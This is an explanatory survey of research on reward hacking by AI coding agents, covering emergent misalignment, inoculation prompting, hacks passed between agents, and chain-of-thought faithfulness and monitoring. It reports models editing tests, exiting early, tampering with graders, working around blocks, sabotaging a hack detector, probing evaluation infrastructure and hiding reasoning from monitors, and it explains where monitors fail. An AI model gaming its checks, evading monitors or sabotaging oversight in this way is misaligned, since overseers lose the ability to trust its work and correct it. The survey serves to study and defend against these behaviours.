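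Giving models an honest alternative to cheating is easy and can greatly reduce how often they cheat. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for a person, cheating on the software repairs with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, a prompt telling the model to stop and explain flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. METR's requests may have failed partly because they forbade cheating without offering an alternative, although the tasks and models also differed.

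### Removing leaks

For software repairs, the answer is often online, because programmers fixed the bug years ago. The Qwen team deleted later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. It then examined how often an agent took various shortcuts, and how often those attempts passed:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
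| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up fixes elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that cleaning up the environment reduced the advantage agents gained from the shortcuts it knew about, but that actively searching for the solution still helped them. This is plausible, but the figures are not enough to confirm it. Agents might tamper with the scripts mainly when they are already stuck, which would lower the pass rate for tampering even if it sometimes worked.

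Leaks also affect tests of finished models. Rogero reports a June 2026 audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which covered 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs. Cursor's auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

### Penalties and audits during training

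Developers can also change the reward when they detect cheating. In the example with 8 attempts, scoring both cheats as failures would give the honest pass +2.65 and everything else −0.38. A smaller penalty may not be enough. If each cheat earned 0.5 instead of 1, it would still get +0.71, because 0.5 is above the group's average of 0.25.

Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B, and larger ones worked better. Penalties brought cheating below 20% while the model kept improving at the real task. Telling the model during training not to alter the tests also suppressed cheating, but the stricter wording drove honest success to zero. Removing the cheating examples before any reinforcement learning worked best, keeping cheating near zero while the model solved about 78% of problems honestly. This requires a reliable way to recognise bad examples, which Countdown-Code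 provides by design but most real tasks lack.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a way to catch cheating without knowing the right answer. During training, a monitor examines the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the commands it ran, the websites it visited, the files it opened or edited and its final code. If the trajectory matches a listed form of cheating, such as searching for the original fix, the agent receives a penalty. An AI reviewer periodically reads recent trajectories and adds new forms of cheating to the list.

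The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three sets of software repairs. On average, the share of attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% to 0.56% with monitoring, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The overall pass rate therefore fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the monitored model would have looked worse on test results alone.

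However, the monitor that shaped the training also defined what counted as cheating in the results. A model that had learned a shortcut missing from the list would look clean. Zhong and colleagues show how easily an automated reader can miss cheating. Their AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the self-contained problems, but only 42% to 65% on the software repairs. They were reading a different kind of record with a general prompt, so Qwen's more specialised monitor may do better. An independent check by people would make the 0.56% much more convincing. (Monitors that read a model's written reasoning raise further problems of their own.)

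### Is cheating just an engineering bug?

A sceptic could argue that researchers in most of these experiments give models a way to cheat and then report that the models use it. ImpossibleBench and Countdown-Code both let the model edit the tests. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which uses a similar set-up, acknowledges that real coding systems may not give agents such access, and that restricting permissions is generally simpler than its own more elaborate remedy. Ordinary precautions in Thaman's hardened environment removed nearly 88% of exploits, which is strong evidence for the sceptic's view.

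But an environment that looks secure on easy tasks may fail on harder ones. In the same benchmark, Thaman made the honest work harder, with more data and tighter budgets, while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The typical number of steps in an honest solution rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the increase for Claude is too small to mean much alone. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because an impossible task has no honest solution to make harder, and cheating in a complicated project takes more work.

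Agents also look for workarounds when a designer blocks an exploit. Rogero recounts that after the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with different commands. In one of UK AISI's tests, where a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed because those systems were well built, which supports the case for good engineering. But that engineering also has to cover the infrastructure around a coding or hacking test, which designers would not normally think of as part of the grader.

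The engineering view also leaves out how training changes the model. In the same environment, the models Thaman tested cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%, and UK AISI concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating. Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat in Countdown-Code and then cheated on HumanEval, which required a different exploit, so fixing Countdown-Code after training would not have removed the behavior.

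*The Verification Horizon* goes to the other extreme and calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective. That is too strong as a prediction of how often models will hack, given the Claude models' near-zero rates and the paper's own success at reducing hacking. Its advice to keep improving the verifier as the model improves is sounder. Developers should fix individual exploits as bugs, but a model that gets better at solving problems also gets better at finding exploits, so a verifier that was adequate for one model may not be for its successor.

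## Whether learning to cheat makes models worse in general

Qwen2.5-7B's cheating carried over from Countdown-Code to ordinary programming problems, so it may have learned a general habit of satisfying the grader instead of the user. More worryingly, rewards for cheating might also teach a model to lie, commit sabotage and help criminals, which would be a case of emergent misalignment.

One explanation starts from pretraining. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes language models as learning many "personas", or types of people, from the text they read. Training strengthens whatever in the model produced a rewarded answer. If human writing links cheating with dishonest characters, the easiest way for training to increase cheating may be to make the model act more like such a character, and so take on the character's other traits. *Reward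 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a more gradual process, in which a shortcut develops into a general strategy of pursuing whatever the model can get an evaluator to reward.

### Anthropic's experiment

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, tested whether learning to cheat makes a model worse in general, using coding environments from Anthropic's own training of Claude. They chose environments where they knew a model could cheat. A program could exit with a success code before any test failed, return an object that counted as equal to everything, or add a configuration file that made the testing tool report failures as passes.

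The researchers first taught the model about these hacks. In one version of the experiment, they continued pretraining on synthetic documents that described the hacks. In the other, they described the hacks in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They then ran reinforcement learning with the test results as the reward, and the model learned to hack.

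Scores on all the misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to cheat. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, it reasoned about hiding malicious aims behind a friendly answer in about half of its responses. They also had it use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to work on the software for their own research project, which included a detector for reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the work in a way that would make cheating harder to detect. The training had not rewarded either behaviour.

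After ordinary safety training, which used RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved as an agent. Using more varied safety prompts worked better, as did preventing the hacking.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can easily miss this kind of partial repair. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the system prompt told the model to write its answer inside a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was 22.3%. Training on harmless chat afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. A model trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless chats gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, which was still about ten times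 its rate without the prompt.

### Cheating on harmless tasks

The hacks in Anthropic's experiment were clearly improper, so the model may have learned to break rules. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used milder hacks in *School of Reward Hacks*. They wrote over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the stated grading method on short tasks, such as composing a poem or coding a simple function. They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models to imitate these examples, without reinforcement learning.

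The models then gamed other tasks and chose graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. This broader misconduct was much less consistent across models than the gaming.

The same pattern appears in newer models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) trained three open models on the School of Reward Hacks data. On a scale of 0 to 100 for gaming the metric, Qwen3.6-27B scored 78, Gemma-4-31B scored 81 and OLMo-3.1-32B scored 44. The paper also tested the models on general questions, under prompts that invited reward hacking. Training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 12.0% to 30.4% for Qwen but only from 11.8% to 12.7% for Gemma, and OLMo stayed at zero. Gemma learned to game metrics at least as well as Qwen without becoming noticeably more misaligned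 on these questions.

### Replications and objections

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) is the clearest replication of Anthropic's result. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO for 24 steps on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and used the system prompt to hint at the available hacks. Their misalignment score combined an automated audit of conversations with two scenarios adapted from Anthropic's. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. In the other, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

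Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, with no similar rise in runs where it never learned to, so reinforcement learning alone probably did not cause the change. However, Jose and Stastny used only one model and one environment, and they gave the model hints about what to try.

An earlier attempt at UK AISI had less consistent results. Researchers trained four open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, with hacks and tests based on Anthropic's. Most learned to hack, but broad misalignment varied greatly between models and between tests. One 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of general questions. The researchers also had to correct tests that counted gibberish and confusion as misalignment, a particular risk with small models.

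A more basic objection is that all these experiments gave the models information about the hacks. Training on synthetic documents could lead a model to associate cheating with bad character before reinforcement learning begins. Jose and Stastny found some misalignment after training on documents alone, even though their documents described reward hacking favourably. They report that MacDiarmid and colleagues avoided a similar effect from one set of documents only by reducing its share of the training text to 1%.

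Researchers in the MATS fellowship trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of hackable coding tasks without planting knowledge of the hacks, leaving the models to discover them. GPT-OSS learned, for example, to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models hacked more often on new tasks, especially ones similar to their training, but the training produced essentially no broad misalignment on Anthropic's tests. Both could become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so they were not simply immune. The researchers caution that nearly all the tasks were software engineering and that longer training might have changed the result.

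Some production models also cheat without showing a generally malicious character. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning before any safety training. It found no misaligned persona, and no misaligned behaviour or reasoning on two of the tests from Anthropic's study. However, successful reward hacking was also very rare during that stretch, which weakens this evidence.

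The model's reasoning about how it was being graded or watched, which OpenAI calls metagaming, did increase. In safety tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that its alignment might be under test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also searched more often for a grader. The model still took misaligned actions in some of these tests, such as falsifying records, so the absence of a villainous persona does not make it safe.

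The evidence that learning one cheat leads models to others is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them malicious in general. Cheating can lead to malice, as it did at Anthropic and in Llama-3.3-70B, but this seems to depend on the model, how it learned about the hacks and what other training it received. The good behaviour of commercial models does not refute Anthropic's finding, because developers also give those models the kinds of safety training that reduced the effect.

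### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Another remedy from MacDiarmid and colleagues, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions rather than preventing the cheating. During training, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour or say that it is acceptable. They remove that instruction before people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied this to models that learn by imitating examples. One of their training sets paired programming problems with solutions that worked only for the visible test. They added an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" during training, then tested the model without it. Even when every training example was a hack, two of the four inoculation prompts left a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model better at solving problems correctly than before training. The model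 could still learn Python and the required format from the bad solutions.

There are two main explanations for why this works. First, the instruction may itself lead the model to cheat, so training does less to change how the model behaves without it. In support of this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally protected better against learning it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. Second, a model that takes a shortcut the user permits is being obedient, so it need not become more like a dishonest person.

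Africa and Holmes cite work that attributes part of the effect to using a fixed prompt during training, which ties the behaviour to that prompt whatever its content. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, such as one against writing code in C#, and these worked much worse.

In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still hacked in over 99% of attempts. Jose and Stastny got a similar result with a prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models hacked but scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. The UK AISI replication found no measurable benefit. In Countdown-Code, where Khalifa and colleagues removed the prompt before testing, inoculation almost eliminated the cheating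 itself.

Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the message before reinforcement learning, by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. To check this, they trained models on other documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, those models did reason more in that way. A model's stated opinion of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating.

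According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### When inoculation leaves a trigger

Inoculation can tie bad behaviour to the training prompt instead of removing it, so a user who types something similar may trigger it. Africa and Holmes tested this with models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. After a form of inoculation that also used clean examples, Qwen, when given the inoculation prompt, gave misaligned answers to 32% of general questions.

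Even an innocent inoculation prompt can act as a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Hitler persona, and inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models needed a particular answer format to claim to be Hitler at all. Most rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but with the inoculation prompt, nearly 100% of responses did. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona much more reliably, so the effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

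These models imitated existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. That difference seems to reduce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. The same prompt later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar but harmless prompts produced no misaligned answers. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

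Africa and Holmes propose making the trigger harder to reach by replacing the English instruction with a new token. They teach the model what the token means, use it during training and delete it before release. On the sports task, this cut Qwen's rate of misbehaviour under the English prompt from 32% to 0.1%. After training on School of Reward Hacks data, it cut the rate from 14.7% to 1.6%. The method failed for flattery and harassment. Because it hides the behaviour rather than erasing it, attackers with access to a model's weights could also recover much of the sports misbehaviour in Gemma and some of it in OLMo.

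Inoculation has other drawbacks. Developers must know what behaviour to expect, and an instruction to cheat can speed up cheating during training. Wichers and colleagues found signs that protection weakens with longer training. In two of six models, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request. Small changes of wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

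### Cheating that passes between agents

A model can also pick up a cheat from another agent's work, without further training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using the same three hacks as Anthropic. They trained four open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B) for 500 steps of GRPO on hard programming problems. All four learned to hack, whether the hacks were described in the prompt or in synthetic documents.

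The researchers then used two of the models that had read the documents as sources. Each source supplied solutions to other problems, all of which had passed a vulnerable test system, and a fresh model used them as references for its own code. Hu and colleagues counted a confirmed hack only when the code contained a known exploit, passed the vulnerable system and failed a stricter one. With ten references, the shares of confirmed hacks included:

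| Model receiving the code | Qwen source (test configuration file) | Gemma source (early exit) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The configuration file probably spread more easily because it looks like a normal part of a test setup, whereas an early exit has no obvious purpose. Some of this copying may therefore be careless rather than deliberate cheating. A low hacking rate on the first attempt can also understate how often a model will hack. GPT-5.5 rarely copied the configuration hack at first, but when its first attempt failed and it received the error report, it then hacked in 24.9% of those cases.

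Planted knowledge mattered here too. Sources that had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, spread almost no hacks.

Hu and colleagues also followed chains in which each agent learned from the previous one's passing code. They derived a condition for a small share of hacks to grow:

*R* = *k* × *θ* / *u*,

where *k* is the number of reference solutions, *θ* is the chance that an agent adopts a hack when exactly one reference contains it, and *u* is the agent's success rate when none does. Hacks spread if *R* is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose an agent sees 5 references and has a 10% chance of copying a single hack. If it solves 25% of problems on its own, *R* is 5 × 0.10 / 0.25 = 2, and a small share of hacks roughly doubles at each step. If it solves 80%, *R* is about 0.63 and honest solutions crowd the hacks out. On hard problems, Gemini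 3.1 Pro's early-exit hacks did multiply along the chain, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

Hacks also spread through shared memory and written plans. When the Qwen source acted as a planner and could revise its plans after each failure, Llama-3.3-70B produced a hack on 40.9% of problems, compared with none under a clean planner. Some models that assigned tasks also chose the hacking agent more often, because its test record looked good.

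Asking a model whether its code really solved the problem reduced hacking in every model tested, though most still produced some hacks. As an alternative, Hu and colleagues tested separate reviewing models, which blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the vulnerable tests.

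## Whether written reasoning reflects what the model does

A model that cheats on a coding task may describe the cheat in its chain of thought or write a plausible account of fixing the bug. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers have no independent record of a model's internal process to compare with the text, so they test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing what else changes.

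### The hint test

The most common method plants a hint in a multiple-choice question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Pick a different option and ask again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
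4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases credits the hint.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) gives the usual score as a fraction:

score = switches to the hinted option that credit the hint / all switches to the hinted option.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. With the hint, it keeps its answer on 50, switches to the hinted option on 40 and switches to one of the other two options on 10. Only those 40 questions where it switches to the hinted option count toward the score, so if the reasoning credits the hint in 10 of them, the score is 25%.

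Some of those 40 switches may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The 10 switches to unhinted options suggest about 5 chance switches per option. Removing 5 from the 40 raises the score to 10/35, or 29%. This correction can still be too small. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 difficult science questions twice without a hint. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the correct answers, the test could have counted those 16 as concealed use of the hint.

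### Tests before reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biasing features into prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention it.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the questions alone and edited the reasoning. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and RLHF training. Each edit tested for a different problem:

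| Edit | Suspected problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The model had already settled on its answer | Reasoning changed the answer under 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but over 60% on algebra problems |
| Insert a mistake | The model ignores what it has written | Similar differences between tasks |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | The extra tokens allow hidden computation | No gain in accuracy from the dots |
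| Paraphrase the reasoning | The wording carries hidden information | Accuracy barely changed |

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without reasoning, so how much a model relies on its reasoning depends on how hard the task is for that model.

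The last two results are reassuring about hidden messages, but they come from models not trained to reason at length, so they don't address Demski's worry that o1-style training would reward any wording that works.

### Anthropic's results on reasoning models

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and information from an unethical source. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning on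 outcomes improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off.

In a separate result on reward hacking, reinforcement learning made the models use hints more often to earn reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is more worrying than the 25% and 39% figures because training had taught the models a shortcut that someone reading their reasoning would almost never have seen.

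Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models mentioned the hint more often in their reasoning (about 87.5% of cases, by a keyword count) than in the answer that followed (28.6%). Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

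These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the cases. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between papers mean little. The percentages also vary with the kind of hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's test on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

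### When a model needs its reasoning

METR accepted that chains of thought leave things out, but argued that this matters less than it seems. It suggested treating the text as a scratchpad for work the model cannot do without writing it out, rather than as the model's account of its own reasoning. A model can use a hint that states the answer without doing any such work, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the chain of thought.

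To test this, METR collected mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model had failed in all 10 attempts. If the model then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues, some of which gave the answer directly. In a harder one, two colleagues discussed a brainteaser by email, and the model had to solve the brainteaser and add 4. METR also asked each model to decode each clue without writing anything first. If the model assigned the right answer a probability of 1% or less, METR classed the clue as one that required a chain of thought.

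METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. In 21,272 attempts with clues that required a chain of thought, it found only three where the text plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. The three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were easy enough for the models to use without writing out their reasoning. METR also built an automatic detector that caught about 99% of clue use, even when the clues were easy.

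METR's standard was lenient. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR would count this reasoning as faithful because it shows the calculation, even though the model gave a false source for the numbers. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they did so unreliably, even when the clue was complex. The lenient standard is reasonable for monitoring, where someone needs to spot the calculation whether or not the model is honest about its source, but it is too weak for anyone who wants to rely on the model's explanation being true.

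The experiment was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a prompt that pressed models to use the clues, which may also have made the models more likely to mention them. Professional prompt-writers spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their reasoning. One prompt told the model to think like a caveman who felt answers in the stars, and the model credited the stars but still wrote out the arithmetic. METR warns that prompting may not reveal a model's full ability to hide its reasoning, and that further training might teach it to hide more.

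Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why some reasoning has to appear in the text. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the model can return a late result to the early layers only by writing it as a token. Any calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity of thinking out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where the model could have done the task without the text. Further training could remove a propensity, but a model cannot stop writing reasoning it needs without losing the ability to do the task.

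Google DeepMind independently reached a similar conclusion. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) summarises its finding that chains of thought are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Models sometimes keep writing out reasoning after they have already reached an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this performative reasoning in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict its final answer from partway through the chain of thought. They also interrupted the model to make it answer early, and had another language model judge whether the text so far had revealed an answer.

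On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probes improved and how fast the text-reading model did, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so a good deal of that model's reasoning was performative even on the hard questions. Backtracking and sudden realisations, often marked by a "wait" in the transcript, appeared almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted a lot, so they are often not merely performative.

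In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (May 2026) compared when nine open models committed to an answer internally with when they stated it in their written reasoning, across seven benchmarks. At each step, they used activations to estimate the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and treated anything above 30% as a commitment. They then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were steps where the internal estimate had stopped changing but the model kept writing as though still deliberating.

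Much of that text seems not to affect the model's answer. When the researchers replaced it with other text, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy was also 7.8 points higher when they cut the reasoning off at such a step than when they cut it off at a random step. The second result is weaker evidence, because these steps may come later, when the model has already done more of the necessary reasoning.

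Li and colleagues also found that timing agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, which seems to contradict METR's finding. The correlation was moderate (−0.42) and depended heavily on one planning benchmark. METR checked whether the necessary steps appeared anywhere in the text, while Li and colleagues checked whether the text showed when the model had settled on its answer. A chain of thought can contain every step the model needed and still continue for several paragraphs after the model has settled on its answer. Li and colleagues' measure is also rough. Its 30% threshold for commitment is low, although results were stable for thresholds from 10% to 50%. It also tracks only the correct answer, even when the model ends up choosing a wrong one.

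### Training for faithfulness

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on the hint test. A second model reads the chain of thought that the first model wrote for a question with a hint, then predicts what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to say how the hint influenced its answer. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. Training also penalizes the model for claiming that a hint influenced its answer when it did not, so the model cannot succeed by mentioning every hint.

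For GPT-OSS-120B, this raised a score that combines correct detections with avoided false alarms by about 35 points. But when the researchers replaced hints with more general changes to the question, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and training on hints in favour of an answer did not carry over to hints against one. The models may largely have learned when to write a sentence about being influenced. The method also trains directly on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has tried to avoid.

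Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, kept the reward the same but changed how the model learns from it. In ordinary GRPO, every token of a successful attempt contributes to the update, so the model can learn to answer directly from the prompt without relying on its chain of thought. In the most consistent of their four methods, only the positions in the chain of thought directly change the model's weights.

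One experiment tested the modified training on a coding task with an obvious hack. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had to repair faulty programs and could see the tests. It learned to write lookup tables containing the expected outputs, so its pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but stayed around 32% on hidden ones. After ordinary training, the model's reasoning almost never revealed the lookup tables. The modified training made it reveal them much more often but did not stop the cheating.

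The effect also carried over to hints that a model had never seen in training. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, using either ordinary or modified training, and then gave it wrong hints. The model followed them about as often in both cases, but ordinary training made it less and less likely to say so, while the modified training did not. These are small models, and nobody has yet shown that the modified training works over the much longer training that commercial models receive.

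### Which tests bear on safety

Jia and colleagues split faithfulness into three properties, writing *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer:

- The reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known, so that *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
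- It is necessary if changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Hint tests measure whether a chain of thought is complete. A failure shows that something influenced the answer without appearing in the text, which could be true of almost any short explanation of a complicated process. Zaman and Srivastava found that many chains of thought that failed a hint test, more than half in some models, passed other tests of faithfulness. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also penalizes models for not mentioning misleading hints that they did not follow, which measures thoroughness and is weak evidence of concealment.

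Incomplete written reasoning becomes a safety problem when the harmful behaviour takes little thought. METR's examples are considering a protected characteristic when reviewing a résumé and behaving slightly differently during a test. Simple reward hacks also take little thought, since a model can make a program exit early with a success code by writing one line. Chen and colleagues' figure of under 2% is directly relevant to such behaviour, and developers need to check what the model did as well as what it wrote.

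For sabotage or deception that requires long planning, the more relevant tests measure whether a model can do the task without writing out its reasoning and, when it can't, whether the text shows the necessary steps. METR's experiment had encouraging results on both, but decoding a clue is only loosely similar to planning sabotage. Korbak and colleagues point out that even on a hard task, the visible reasoning could be harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. For example, a model might need to write out how to change a large program, but not why it chose a change that weakens security.

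## Monitoring the chain of thought for misbehaviour

A chain of thought can reveal cheating even when it is incomplete. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second language model, the monitor, reads what the first model wrote and flags signs of misconduct. The simplest monitor is an ordinary chat model with a prompt describing what to look for. A monitor may see only the reasoning, or it may also see the agent's commands, file edits and final answer. Developers can block a flagged response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely.

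Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions and outputs. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits part of the calculation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Monitoring fails when the text lacks the relevant information or when the monitor cannot understand it.

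### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

Developers train a chatbot's answers to look helpful and harmless, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the step-by-step reasoning of older chatbots was under the same pressure. Training that rewards only the outcome doesn't put this pressure directly on the chain of thought, so the reasoning can contain things that would lower the model's reward if they appeared in its answer. Writing down a plan to cheat may also help the model carry it out. Once a model has written that it will try to skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to fix the code. If the cheat passes, training reinforces both the cheat and the written plan.

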